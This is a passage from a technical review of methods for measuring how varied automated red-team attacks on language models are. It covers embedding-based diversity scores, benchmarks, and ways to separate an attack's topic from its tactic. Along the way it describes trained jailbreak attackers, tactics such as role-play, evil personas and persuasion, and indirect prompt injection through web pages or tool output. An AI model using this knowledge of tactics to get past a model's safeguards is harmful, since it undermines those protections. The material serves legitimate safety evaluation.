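Conclusions about diversity can reverse depending on whether the sampling unit is the attack or the run. Suppose an attacker makes ten runs of 100 attacks, and each run uses a single tactic that no other run uses. Rarefying to 100 attacks gives almost exactly ten tactics, although a new run of 100 would show only one. The Good–Turing estimate of coverage is 100% by attack, because no tactic appears only once among the 1,000 attacks. By run it is 0%, because each tactic appears in only one run, and an eleventh run would probably use a new tactic. Tava's resampling of whole behaviours, which keeps the attacks on each together, guards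 against a similar problem.

Deduplication causes a different problem because it destroys the counts these estimates depend on. If a filter keeps one attack from each cluster in X and Y, every cluster becomes a singleton and the estimated coverage of both sets falls to zero. Rarefaction then gives 15 clusters for 15 attacks from X, the same as for Y, which hides the dominance of one cluster in X. Researchers can preserve this information by recording the size of each cluster before removing duplicates.

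A clustering method with a minimum cluster size of five removes all singletons (clusters of one), so the estimated coverage is 100% if unassigned attacks are ignored. Garbled attacks have the opposite effect, because each may form its own cluster and make it seem that more of the attacker's kinds of attack remain unseen.

### Prompts, successes or compute

A fair comparison also depends on what the two sets should have in common. Suppose the attackers behind X and Y each made 2,000 attempts, and 50% of the first attacker's attempts succeeded but only 2.5% of the second's. The first attacker found 20 kinds of failure and the second found 15. These raw counts fairly compare how many kinds each attacker found in the same number of attempts. Rarefying to 50 successes instead measures how varied each attacker's successes are.

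Matching by successes removes the effect of the success rate, but it can favour an attacker that rarely succeeds. The first attacker needs two attempts per success and the second needs 40. That difference matters to a developer who pays for every attempt. A developer with plenty of attempts but little time to study failures may prefer the second attacker.

Zhao and colleagues instead compared attackers at three matched levels of success rate. They excluded an untrained attacker because its success rate was much lower, even though its prompts were closer to a human-written set. *PersonaTeaming* scores only successful prompts, and their number can differ between attackers. Because the score is a mean over pairs, the difference mainly affects its precision.

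Systems that make the same number of attempts can still need different amounts of compute. RainbowPlus and Rainbow Teaming each ran for 1,000 iterations. Against the open model Gemma-2-9b, RainbowPlus took 8.4 hours and Rainbow Teaming took 1.2. Against Llama-3.1-8B, RainbowPlus took 10.8 hours and Rainbow Teaming took 14.8. A comparison at equal running time could therefore favour different systems on different targets.

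Sampling error remains after any of these matches. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) cites earlier warnings that small evaluations give wide intervals and unreliable comparisons. Rarefying a large set to 50 attacks gives a precise average over its subsets, but a set that started with 50 is still a single sample. Repeating the whole search several times would show how much the cluster count varies from run to run.

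## How the measures perform on known answers and with different embedding models

One way to test a diversity measure is to build sets of texts in a known order of diversity and check whether the scores follow that order. Su and colleagues built such a test, EmbDivBench, for the 21 measures they had collected.

### How EmbDivBench works

Each test in EmbDivBench has five sets of 10,000 items. The items fall into categories, and the categories fall into broader groups. The five sets differ in variety, balance or disparity, while the other two properties stay the same:

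| Property tested | Least diverse set | Most diverse set | Constant in all five sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety | 10 categories | 50 categories | equal category sizes, 10 groups |
| Balance | one category with 50% of the items, four more with 30% | 50 equal categories | 50 categories, 10 groups |
| Disparity | 50 categories in 10 groups | 50 categories in 50 groups | equal category sizes |

The tests have a simulated version and a text version. In the simulated version, the items are random vectors scattered around category centres, which are scattered around group centres. This version contains no text, so no embedding model can distort the result. In the text version, the items are sentences from English Wikipedia, the groups are domains such as the humanities, and the categories are topics such as anthropology. Su and colleagues embedded these sentences with MiniLM, a small model built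 to place sentences with similar meanings close together.

The text version is less exact. When one of the researchers checked 750 sentences, 17.9% contained nothing to indicate their assigned topic. The error rate did not rise or fall consistently from the least to the most diverse sets, so it probably doesn't favour ranking the sets in the wrong order.

The result for each measure is a rank correlation, averaged over five random versions of the test. The correlation is 1 if the scores put all five sets in the right order, 0.9 if two neighbouring sets swap places, and −1 if the order is fully reversed. It does not depend on how far apart the scores are.

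### Graph Entropy, Chamfer distance and the spanning tree

Three of the measures that did well in EmbDivBench can be computed by hand for the toy sets.

**Graph Entropy** measures how evenly each text's distances to the others are spread. For each text, it divides each distance by the total of that text's distances and takes the Shannon entropy of these shares. It then adds up the entropies for all the texts. In Set A, every prompt is 0.1 away from two others and 0.9 away from three. The shares are 0.034 twice and 0.310 three times, which gives an entropy of 1.32 per prompt and 7.93 for the set. In Set B, each prompt is equally far from the other five, so the entropy is ln 5 = 1.61 per prompt and 9.66 for the set.

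**Chamfer distance** is the average distance from each text to its nearest neighbour, so it is 0.1 for Set A and 0.58 for Set B. It is sensitive to near-copies, and sometimes too sensitive. If an attacker wrote every attack exactly twice, the score would be zero no matter how many different attacks there were.

**MST Dispersion** is the total length of the minimum spanning tree, the shortest network of links that connects all the texts. Set A's tree has four links of 0.1 and one of 0.9, for a total of 1.3. Set B's tree has five links of 0.58, for a total of 2.9.

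All three measures should be used only to compare sets of equal size. Graph Entropy and MST Dispersion are sums that grow with the number of texts. Chamfer distance tends to fall as texts are added, because a new text can shorten an existing text's distance to its nearest neighbour but can't lengthen it.

### Results

On the simulated vectors, six measures had a correlation of at least 0.9 for variety, balance and disparity, with little variation between random versions. Mean pairwise cosine distance was one of them, but it did not meet this standard when Su and colleagues repeated the test with vectors of 256 or 1,024 numbers. On the Wikipedia sentences, no measure met the standard, and the average correlation for mean pairwise distance fell to about half its simulated value. Graph Entropy and the Vendi scores of order 1 and order 2 had higher correlations than mean pairwise distance for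 all three properties in both versions.

The best measure in each of the four families had these average correlations on the Wikipedia sentences:

| Measure | Family | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Graph Entropy | graph-based | 0.88 |
| Cluster Inertia | geometry-based | 0.85 |
| Chamfer distance | distance-based | 0.82 |
| Vendi score (order 1) | distribution-based | 0.77 |

Cluster Inertia is the total squared distance between texts and the centres of their k-means clusters. Su and colleagues used 200 clusters, which would be too many for a small red-team set. With 200 attacks, each could have its own cluster, and the score would be zero.

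No measure responds to only one property, so a developer who sees a score rise can't tell from the score alone whether the attacker found new kinds of attack or only used the old ones more evenly. Disparity was the hardest property to detect. The log-determinant, which measures the volume that the embeddings span, correlated perfectly with disparity on the simulated vectors, but the correlation was only 0.24 on the sentences.

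A simple calculation suggests why mean pairwise distance doesn't reliably track variety. Suppose two sentences are 0.7 apart on average if they share a topic and 0.9 apart if they don't. With ten equal topics, one pair in ten shares a topic, so the mean is 0.880. It rises to 0.895 with 40 topics and 0.896 with 50. If the last ten topics are slightly closer to the rest than the first 40 are to each other, the mean will fall instead.

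Su and colleagues advise against using mean pairwise distance. They recommend Chamfer distance or MST Dispersion for variety, Graph Entropy for balance, and MST Dispersion for disparity. For a single overall measure, they recommend Graph Entropy, followed by the Vendi score. On 10,000 texts, the Vendi score took about 0.3 seconds, Graph Entropy took 11 seconds, and the area under the magnitude curve took 17 minutes.

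### Sets with fewer than ten kinds

Every set in EmbDivBench has at least ten categories. An attacker that settles on one or two templates falls outside this range, where the recommended measures can behave very differently. The table shows scores for 1,000 invented attacks split into equal groups. As in Set A, the distance is 0.1 within a group and 0.9 between groups.

| Number of groups | 1 | 2 | 10 | 50 |
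|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Vendi score | 2.8 | 5.1 | 20.9 | 80.0 |
| Graph Entropy | 6,907 | 6,539 | 6,841 | 6,894 |
| Chamfer distance | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| MST Dispersion | 99.9 | 100.7 | 107.1 | 139.1 |

Graph Entropy rises as the number of groups increases from 10 to 50, as it should, but it is highest for a thousand rewordings of a single attack. The formula uses only ratios between distances, so a set whose distances are all equally tiny scores the same as one whose distances are all equally large. Adding a second group makes the distances uneven and lowers the score. An attacker that narrowed to a single template could therefore appear to become more diverse.

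A weaker version of this problem appears in real text. In a test of their *emb-diversity* software, Su and colleagues scored 1,000 lines of news, 1,000 lines from scientific abstracts, and a mixture of the same size:

| Measure | News | Abstracts | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendi score | 90.1 | 106.0 | 137.6 |
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.812 | 0.854 | 0.917 |
| Graph Entropy | 6,898.4 | 6,897.6 | 6,897.5 |

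The mixture is more diverse than either source by the Vendi score and mean pairwise distance, but slightly less diverse than both by Graph Entropy. Graph Entropy is also higher for news than for the abstracts, while the other two measures are higher for the abstracts. The differences in Graph Entropy are tiny, partly because all three sets score close to the maximum of 6,906.8 for 1,000 texts.

Chamfer distance does not change in the invented example, because every attack has a neighbour 0.1 away. It did better in EmbDivBench, probably because the total number of sentences was fixed. With more topics, there were fewer sentences on each, so the nearest sentence tended to be further away.

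For a developer worried about an attacker collapsing onto a few templates, the Vendi score is a safer choice than the benchmark's overall winner.

### Changing the embedding model

Su and colleagues repeated the Wikipedia tests with two much larger embedding models, Qwen3 and E5. Disparity was still the hardest property to detect, no measure was perfect, and the four families kept the same order. But mean pairwise distance changed a lot:

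| Embedding model | Variety | Balance |
|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | weak | weak |
| Qwen3 | reasonable | reasonable |
| E5 | weak | strong |

Graph Entropy's results also depended on the embedding model. Its correlation with disparity was 0.80 with MiniLM but 0.50 with Qwen3. Averaged over the three models, MST Dispersion correlated more strongly with disparity than Graph Entropy did (0.70 against 0.61), so Su and colleagues recommend it for measuring disparity.

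Most measures did better with Qwen3 than with MiniLM. This may be partly because of how the test was built. Su and colleagues used Qwen3 to embed the names of domains and topics and then picked names that were far apart, so the topics may be easier to tell apart with Qwen3 than with other models.

With an embedding model built to capture writing style, the measures could not detect differences in meaning. The embeddings did not contain that information, so no formula could have recovered it.

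*Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found more stable results. It compared six ways of getting a language model to produce scientific ideas. In standard debate, one of the six, several copies of the model read and revise one another's answers. In the paper's proposed method, Creative-MAD, the copies have different thinking styles, and each sees only the answers whose embeddings are furthest from its own. The table shows average Vendi scores for sets of five answers under five embedding models.

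| Embedding model | Creative-MAD | Range of the other five methods | Creative-MAD's lead over standard debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 3.04 | 2.47–2.61 | 23% |
| Jina | 2.65 | 2.17–2.29 | 22% |
| Qwen3 (small version) | 2.76 | 2.33–2.45 | 17% |
| BGE | 1.86 | 1.63–1.69 | 14% |
| Gemma | 2.36 | 1.89–1.97 | 25% |

Creative-MAD ranked first under all five embedding models. The other four models' rankings of the six methods had an average correlation of 0.93 with MiniLM's ranking. Using several models is especially useful here because Creative-MAD itself uses embedding distances, so a single model might have favoured it.

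The high correlation is less informative about the other five methods, whose scores were close together. Standard debate ranked last under four of the embedding models but fourth under Qwen3. A difference as large as Creative-MAD's lead can remain when the embedding model changes, but a difference of a few hundredths may not.

### Agreement with people

Measures can also be checked against people's judgments of which of two sets is more diverse. Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, asked five doctoral students in AI to compare sets of research proposals written by groups of language-model agents. Each student made 100 comparisons without knowing which kind of group had written each set. The Vendi score agreed with the majority of students in 87% of comparisons, and mean pairwise distance agreed in 81%. Guessing would be right half the time,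 so on a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1, the two measures score 0.74 and 0.62.

If all five students judged the same 100 pairs, the two measures differ by only six pairs, which is weak evidence that the Vendi score is better. Chen and colleagues also tested a third measure, one minus the average cosine similarity between each proposal and the set's average embedding, which agreed in 82% of comparisons. For embeddings of length 1, this measure equals 1 − ‖m‖, where m is the average embedding. Mean pairwise distance also falls as ‖m‖ rises, so it always ranks sets of equal size in the same order as the third measure. The 82% agreement is therefore not separate support for embedding-based measures.

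Nguyen and colleagues ran a smaller comparison of Creative-MAD and standard debate on 40 tasks, with one person judging each task. In 88% of the tasks, the set that the judge found more diverse also had the higher Vendi score. But judges chose the Creative-MAD set in 35 tasks, and that set had the higher Vendi score in 38, so we would expect about 84% agreement even if the judgments and scores were unrelated. These totals also imply that, of the five tasks where the judge found the standard-debate set more diverse, that set had the higher Vendi score in only one.

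The human comparisons and the stable rankings don't contradict EmbDivBench, because the tasks differ in difficulty. EmbDivBench requires a measure to rank sets that may differ only in whether they have 40 or 50 topics. The groups of agents that Chen and colleagues studied had Vendi scores from 4.65 to 8.08, and their proposals probably differed in variety, balance and disparity at once. A measure that responds weakly to each property can still get most of those comparisons right. Nguyen and colleagues tested only the Vendi score under several embedding models, so their result provides no evidence about mean pairwise distance, whose performance in EmbDivBench depended on the embedding model.

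### Why embedding models disagree

**Training objective.** An embedding model is trained to place certain texts close together, and which texts depends on its purpose. MiniLM was trained on pairs of sentences with similar meanings. Su and colleagues point out that Qwen3 and E5 were optimised for retrieval and ranking. A search system works if relevant documents are closer to the query than irrelevant ones, even if the distances are not proportional to differences in meaning. This could affect a measure that averages distances. But the training objective can't be the full explanation, because mean pairwise distance did better with Qwen3 than with MiniLM, and Qwen3 and E5 gave different results despite their similar size and purpose. Su and colleagues leave the cause open.

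**Crowding in one direction.** Many models give all their embeddings a large shared component, which raises every similarity. Suppose one model gives two texts a similarity of s, and another adds a shared component that raises it to 0.9 + 0.1s. Every distance then shrinks to a tenth. Mean pairwise distance falls from 0.58 to 0.058 for both toy sets. The Vendi score falls from 2.66 to 1.25 for Set A and from 4.35 to 1.31 for Set B. Graph Entropy does not change, because the ratios between distances stay the same.

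Crowding that affects all texts equally therefore changes the scores but not which of the two sets scores higher. The order can change when some texts have more of the shared component than others, as Liu and Shu found for longer comments under BGE. Some models also produce hubs, which are embeddings that are the nearest neighbours of unusually many others. Hubs could distort Chamfer distance in particular, because it uses only nearest neighbours.

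Embedding models also differ in the languages they were trained on. A model trained on little text in a language may fail to separate texts with different meanings in that language. EmbDivBench can't detect this problem because all its sentences are in English.

Raw scores from different embedding models can't be compared because they have no common unit. In Nguyen and colleagues' results, the most diverse method scores 1.86 under BGE and the least diverse scores 2.47 under MiniLM, even though the first method scores higher than the second under both models. Su and colleagues report a Vendi score of 89.0 for the human essays under a meaning model and 3.3 under a style model, but this doesn't mean the essays are 27 times as varied in meaning as in style.

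Dividing by a reference score from the same embedding model, as Tava does, doesn't fully remove the dependence on that model. For the same answers, Creative-MAD's lead over standard debate is 14% with BGE and 25% with Gemma.

### A check on a team's own attacks

These tests use Wikipedia sentences and proposals for research or other ideas, not attacks. The categories in EmbDivBench are topics, and a measure that detects more topics may still miss new tactics, which change embeddings less than new topics do. The EmbDivBench sentences are 100 to 300 characters long, while many attacks are much longer. The research proposals all follow one template, so they lack much of the variation in format found in attacks. Before relying on a measure and embedding model, a team should therefore test them on attacks.

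The *emb-diversity* package is free software that lets a team repeat a calculation with another embedding model by changing one setting. It works from Python or the command line and accepts most text-embedding models from the Hugging Face website. By default it reports the Vendi score, Graph Entropy and mean pairwise distance. It includes mean pairwise distance because that measure is widely used, even though the benchmark paper advises against it.

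The team also needs attacks whose topics and tactics people have labelled. Suppose it has four attacks for every combination of ten topics and ten tactics, or 400 in all. It could then run the following check:

1. Draw sets of 40 attacks that use one, two, four or ten tactics. Include four attacks on each topic in every set, so that only the tactics vary.
2. Keep the lengths similar. Su and colleagues used only lines of 201 to 300 characters in their mixture tests to prevent length from distorting the scores.
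3. Repeat the draw many times with different tactics in the smaller sets.
4. Score every set with several measures and at least two embedding models, and count how often each combination gives the right order.
5. Replace half the attacks in a set with light rewordings of the other half, and check that the score falls.

The third step avoids a weakness in one of Su and colleagues' own tests. They mixed up to four sources of text, adding them in order from least to most diverse. The Vendi score rose from 90.1 for one source to 202.7 for four, but the last source, YouTube, scored 192.9 alone. Much of the rise could therefore have come from adding more varied text rather than from having more sources. Tactics may also differ in how diverse their prompts are, because some leave an attacker more freedom in wording than others.

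The set with a single tactic is essential, because it would reveal the fault in Graph Entropy that EmbDivBench does not detect. The repeated draws also help in judging whether a difference between two scores is meaningful. One of nine researchers who tried the *emb-diversity* package complained that its documentation gave little help with this. If scores for sets with the same number of tactics vary by 0.05 from draw to draw, a gap of 0.03 between two attackers is not good evidence that one uses more tactics.

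If a score stays level as tactics are added, that combination of measure and embedding model mostly reflects something other than the range of tactics. The team should choose a combination using the labelled attacks before it scores the attackers it wants to compare. Otherwise, with 22 measures and several embedding models available, it could pick a combination that happens to favour one of the attackers.

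## Why embeddings register topic more than tactic

A new tactic changes an attack's embedding less than a new topic does. In October 2026, Song and colleagues measured the difference. They took 50 topics from AdvBench, a public list of harmful requests, and tactics from two published lists: five from Déjà Vu and nine from PAP, a list of persuasion techniques. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, wrote attacks combining each topic with each tactic. Song and colleagues embedded the attacks with two models and averaged the cosine similarity over three kinds of pair:

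| Tactic list | Embedding model | Same topic, same tactic | Same topic, different tactic | Different topic, same tactic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Déjà Vu | Qwen3 | 0.717 | 0.649 | 0.347 |
| Déjà Vu | text-embedding-3-large | 0.684 | 0.595 | 0.401 |
| PAP | Qwen3 | 0.705 | 0.607 | 0.392 |
| PAP | text-embedding-3-large | 0.682 | 0.553 | 0.388 |

In the first row, changing the tactic lowers the similarity by 0.068, and changing the topic lowers it by 0.370, which is 5.4 times as much. The ratio is 3.2 in the next two rows and 2.3 in the last. Topic matters more in all four settings, but the size of the gap depends on both the embedding model and the list of tactics. It would also depend on the topics, since switching among fifty variations on one crime would presumably lower the similarity less than switching among fifty different crimes.

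Comparing attacks only within a topic, as Tava did, prevents topic from dominating the score, but most of the remaining distance comes from wording. In the first row, two attacks with the same topic and tactic are 0.283 apart, and changing the tactic raises the distance only to 0.351. An attacker that used a new tactic every time would therefore score only 24% higher than one that kept rewording the same tactic, and 28% to 41% higher in the other three settings. Slightly more varied wording could produce the same increase.

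### Training on meaning

The most likely cause is how developers train embedding models. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (Fan, Sachan and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method, in which developers start with a language model that has learned to fill in missing words, then refine it on hundreds of millions of text pairs. This refinement moves the embeddings of paired texts closer together and those of unrelated texts apart. Paired texts usually share a subject but may differ in form, so the model learns to place texts mainly by subject. A direct request and a role-play with the same goal resemble such a pair, while two role-plays about different crimes do not.

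Tactics probably also affect the wording of a prompt less consistently than topics do. Attacks on one topic generally have to mention what they ask for, while two role-plays can have different characters, settings and vocabulary. Both explanations are plausible, but Song and colleagues did not test them.

Embeddings also record a text's form, which can outweigh its topic when it differs consistently across whole texts. When Fan and colleagues clustered senators' tweets together with summaries of bills, some clusters were mostly tweets or mostly summaries. In a set of Swiss court summaries, the direction of greatest variation among the embeddings separated German from French almost perfectly. The tactics that Song and colleagues tested evidently have a weaker effect on embeddings.

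### Subtracting the goals

Beutel and colleagues, at OpenAI, proposed a remedy in December 2024. They trained an attacker to write a series of attacks on one goal, and rewarded each attack for differing from the most similar earlier one in the series. With ordinary embeddings, the attacker could earn this reward by drifting away from the goal. Beutel and colleagues therefore removed the goals from the embeddings first:

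1. Embed all the goals in the current training batch.
2. Find the subspace they span, which contains every point that sums of multiples of the goal embeddings can reach. A standard calculation, the QR decomposition, gives perpendicular directions of length 1 for this subspace. These form the columns of a matrix Q.
3. Subtract each attack's projection onto the subspace, leaving the remainder x − QQᵀx.
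4. Compute the cosine similarity between remainders. The reward is one minus the highest similarity to an earlier attack.

Suppose that embeddings have three numbers and that the goal "urge the user to exercise" has the embedding g = (1, 2, 2). One attack, a = (4, 5, 2), is an open instruction, and another, b = (4, 2, 5), is a short story. Their similarity is

cos(a, b) = (4 × 4 + 5 × 2 + 2 × 5) / 45 = 0.8

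With a single goal, the projection of a is

((a · g) / (g · g)) g = (18/9) g = (2, 4, 4)

which leaves a remainder of (2, 1, −2). The projection of b is also (2, 4, 4), and its remainder is (2, −2, 1). The remainders are at a right angle, so the distance between the two attacks rises from 0.2 to 1. A rewording of the open instruction at (5, 7, 4) has the same remainder as a, so the distance between those two falls from 0.01 to 0.

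Beutel and colleagues tested the method with attackers the size of GPT-3.5 against GPT-4 Turbo. In the safety experiment, each attacker wrote ten attacks for each of 654 test goals, and a moderation classifier labeled which attacks drew unsafe replies. Results for the trained attackers are averages over three training runs. "Tactic diversity" is the diversity score after subtracting the goals.

| Attacker | Overall diversity | Tactic diversity | Attack success rate |
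|---|---|---|---|
| Not trained to attack, shown one example | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| Trained on success only | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.96 |
| Trained with Hong and colleagues' reward | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.69 |
| Trained on success and closeness to an example attack | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.89 |
| Series of attacks, rewarded for overall distance | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.86 |
| Series of attacks, rewarded for distance after subtracting goals | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.79 |

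The attacker trained only on success almost always succeeded, but its attacks hardly varied. Subtracting the goals from the reward raised tactic diversity from 0.38 to 0.48 and lowered the success rate from 0.86 to 0.79. Overall diversity stayed near 0.15, so the overall score alone would not have shown the change.

The evidence for the improvement is modest. The 0.38 has a reported error of 0.14, and the attacker that scored 0.48 had trained on almost the same quantity. These attackers also mostly did not follow their assigned goals. When a judge checked for the specific goal rather than unsafe content in general, the attackers that wrote series had a success rate of 0.03. The subtracted goals may therefore have had little to do with the attacks' topics. If so, some topic differences would have remained and counted as tactic diversity.

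A second experiment mostly avoids the last problem because success meant achieving the assigned goal. It used indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or tool output that the target model reads. Tactic diversity rose from 0.50 to 0.62, overall diversity stayed at 0.20, and the success rate fell from 0.42 to 0.35.

Beutel and colleagues read examples from the safety experiment and found that the attacks trained with Hong and colleagues' reward were "fairly uniform to the human eye" despite their seemingly high diversity scores. Those attacks scored four times as high on tactic diversity as those trained on success alone. A higher score after subtracting the goals therefore doesn't prove that a reader would recognise new tactics.

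### Linear concept erasure

Song and colleagues remove topic with a more exact method, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) designed to remove a labelled property from embeddings. It needs attacks labelled by topic and removes only the directions in which the topics' average embeddings differ. With C topics, there are at most C − 1 such directions.

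After erasure, every topic has the same average embedding. Belrose and colleagues prove that no linear classifier can predict the topic better than a guess that ignores the embedding if and only if these averages are equal. A linear classifier's score is a weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates, with fixed weights, so its average score for a topic equals its score at that topic's average embedding. Equal average embeddings therefore give every topic the same average score.

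Many transformations would meet this condition, including one that moves every text to the same point. LEACE is the one that changes the embeddings least, measured by the average squared distance between old and new positions:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average of all the embeddings, and W rescales them so that they vary equally in every direction. P projects onto the rescaled directions that correlate with topic, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. The result is usually an oblique projection, so the embeddings do not move at right angles to the space that remains. The condition fixes only which directions must be removed, so LEACE can choose the remaining space to make the embeddings move less on average.

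Erasure can work well on text embeddings. Fan and colleagues removed information about documents' source or language from the output of ten embedding models. For bills and newspaper articles embedded with MiniLM, erasing the source raised cluster purity, which measures how consistently each cluster covers one subject, from 0.346 to 0.507. In a cross-language search test, erasure raised the share of documents whose counterpart was the top result from 0.18 to 0.83. Performance on unrelated search tasks did not decline. But these tests had only two or three sources or languages, so LEACE removed only one or two directions, while erasing 50 topics can remove 49.

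Song and colleagues used LEACE to erase topic information from the embeddings of attacks that ten attackers wrote for the 520 topics in AdvBench. They scored each set of attacks by half its mean cosine distance. Before erasure, with all topics pooled, ADV-LLM scored 0.305 even though it wrote nearly identical attacks within each topic, and their own attacker, CoFiBreak, scored 0.372. After erasure, ADV-LLM scored 0.004 and CoFiBreak 0.363. Most of ADV-LLM's pooled score had come from the topics, which the benchmark supplied to both attackers.

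Erasure also moved CoFiBreak from a tie for fifth place to first. This is partly expected, because CoFiBreak's training reward includes distance after erasing topic, although with a different embedding model. A comparison using the ordinary score, without erasure, is more convincing. On 30 topics from another benchmark, HarmBench, Song and colleagues compared CoFiBreak with a version that had no erasure in its reward. The ordinary within-topic score was 0.259 with erasure in training and 0.220 without it. First attempts succeeded slightly less often with erasure, at 66.7% against 70.7%. The test was small, with only five attacks per topic.

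### What erasure can remove or leave behind

**Phrasing in the goals.** Beutel and colleagues represent each goal by an example attack, which has its own tactic and wording. In the three-number example, suppose the example attack is also an open instruction, with the embedding (3, 3, 0), the sum of g and the open instruction's remainder. Subtracting projections onto this direction leaves (−0.5, 0.5, 2) for the open instruction and (1, −1, 5) for the story. This removes part of the tactic and leaves part of the topic. The similarity of these remainders is 0.82, compared with 0 when the goal contained no tactic and 0.8 before any subtraction.

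**Tactics that go with topics.** LEACE can also remove tactic information if an attacker prefers certain tactics for certain topics. Suppose embeddings have two numbers. The first is 1 for fraud and −1 for theft, and the second is 1 for role-play and −1 for an open instruction. The attacker writes equally often about each crime, but uses role-play for 80% of the attacks about fraud and 20% of those about theft. LEACE then sets the first number to zero and subtracts 0.6 times the topic value from the second:

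| Second number after erasure | Role-play | Open instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.4 | −1.6 |
| Theft | 1.6 | −0.4 |

After erasure, the average for fraud is 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 1.6 = 0, and the average for theft is also 0, so a linear classifier can't detect the topic. But among the role-plays alone, fraud and theft are still clearly apart. Erasure has also shrunk the gap between the average role-play and the average open instruction from 2 to 1.28. If the attacker had used only role-play for fraud and only open instructions for theft, erasure would have moved every attack to the same point.

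He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that this conflict is general for pairs of two-valued labels. If the unwanted label is associated with the wanted one, any erasure that hides the unwanted label from linear classifiers both overall and within each group that shares a value of the wanted label also destroys the wanted label's linear signal. They tested LEACE on four image models' embeddings of face photographs, using 85 pairs of labels. With every model, the erased label remained detectable within groups.

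He and colleagues propose erasing the unwanted label within each group separately. For attacks, this would require a tactic label for every attack used to fit the eraser, and a developer with those labels could count the tactics directly. It is more practical to fit the eraser on attacks from several attackers, so that each topic appears with many tactics. Song and colleagues did this in their evaluation, fitting one eraser on the combined attacks and applying it to every attacker.

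Subtracting many goals from an embedding can remove tactic information even when goals and tactics are unrelated. If the goals span k of the embedding's d dimensions, a vector in a random direction loses k/d of its squared length on average. Beutel and colleagues used text-embedding-ada-002, whose embeddings have 1,536 dimensions. A batch of 300 linearly independent goals would remove about a fifth of such a vector's squared length, and a batch of 1,536 would remove all of it. A tactic diversity score therefore depends on how many goals were in the batch.

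The same limit affects Song and colleagues' results on AdvBench. They computed diversity with a MiniLM model that produces 384-dimensional embeddings, but the average embeddings of 520 topics can differ in up to 519 directions. If those differences fill all 384 dimensions, erasing them completely moves every attack to the same point and reduces every score to zero. CoFiBreak's score of 0.363 suggests that the eraser left some topic information, perhaps because the software ignored weak directions. HarmBench's 159 topics are too few to fill 384 dimensions, so its scores are easier to interpret. On HarmBench, CoFiBreak ranked second with 0.363, just behind TROJail, another trained attacker, with 0.366.

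LEACE can leave non-linear traces of topic, because topics with equal averages can still be easy to tell apart. Suppose attacks on one topic lie at 1 and −1 along some direction, in equal numbers, and attacks on another topic all lie at 0. Both averages are 0, so LEACE changes nothing, but an attack's distance from 0 reveals its topic. Pairwise distances and clusters can still reflect this difference. Song and colleagues acknowledge that non-linear or finer-grained information about topic may remain after erasure.

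The guarantee also holds exactly only for the attacks used to fit the eraser. On new topics, some differences may lie in directions that LEACE did not remove. For CoFiBreak's training, Song and colleagues fitted the first eraser on 104 topics separate from the 416 training topics, then updated the removed directions every 20 training steps using current attacks.

A team can check whether erasure has worked by repeating the comparison of pairs on held-out labelled attacks. If it has, two attacks with the same tactic and different topics should be more similar than two with the same topic and different tactics.

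### Differences from another prompt

Another way to reduce the influence of topic is to subtract the embedding of a related prompt. *PersonaTeaming* subtracts the embedding of the seed prompt that the attacker rewrote. An earlier version of that study, *Persona Teaming* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2025), also subtracts the embedding of the failed prompt nearest to the successful one, to try to isolate the change that turned a failure into a success.

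Subtracting the seed's embedding from the attack's works best if the attack keeps the seed's request. Suppose two seeds on different topics have the embeddings (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and one tactic turns them into attacks at (0.8, 0, 0.6) and (0, 0.8, 0.6). The attacks are 1.13 apart. Subtracting each seed from its attack gives (−0.2, 0, 0.6) and (0, −0.2, 0.6), which are only 0.28 apart because most of the topic cancels out and the shared tactic remains.

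If rewriting a prompt also changes its topic, the difference between its embedding and the seed's contains both the old topic and the new one. This probably happened often in Deng and colleagues' experiments. Their system builds on RainbowPlus, which rewrites prompts to fit different risk categories. Without personas, the mean distance between the embedding differences was 1.65. The embeddings have length 1, so the squared length of each difference is 2 × (1 − similarity to the seed). In a large set, the average squared distance between vectors can't exceed about twice their average squared length, so the successful prompts' similarity to their seeds averaged at most about 0.32. For comparison, attacks on different topics in Song and colleagues' data had similarities of 0.35 to 0.40, although with other embedding models.

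The nearest failed prompt is more likely than other failed prompts to share the successful prompt's topic. On this measure, RainbowPlus scored 0.92 alone and 1.11 when a language model also invented ordinary users as personas. But an attacker with more failed prompts tends to have one closer to each success, which shortens the differences and can lower the score. RainbowPlus failed in 89% of its 2,000 attempts, while the most successful persona condition failed in 72%, so the two scores aren't fully comparable. The nearest failed prompt may also differ from the successful one in ways that didn't affect the target's response.

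### Style embeddings and internal activations

An embedding model built to capture style might ignore topic without any subtraction, because Su and colleagues found that measures based on one could not detect differences in meaning. But it might also miss differences between tactics, since many tactics differ partly in meaning. A false claim of authority and a hypothetical question can have the same tone, sentence length and punctuation, so a style model might place them close together. Such a model could help to detect changes of tone or format, but a team would still have to test it on attacks with known tactics.

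A prompt can also be represented by the target model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing the prompt. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) studied 25 types of attack and 352 harmful requests in four small open models. For each request, they recorded the activations in a middle layer at the end of the prompt, with and without the attack, and subtracted one from the other. The request is the same both times, so much of the topic should cancel out.

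In a plot of the two main directions of variation, the differences for the most effective attacks clustered clearly by type. In two of the models, related types, such as attacks based on fiction or on an evil persona, also lay close together. However, most types used the same text for every request, which makes clusters easier to find than among freely written attacks. The method also requires access to the target's activations and a plain version of each request, and the results could change with the target.

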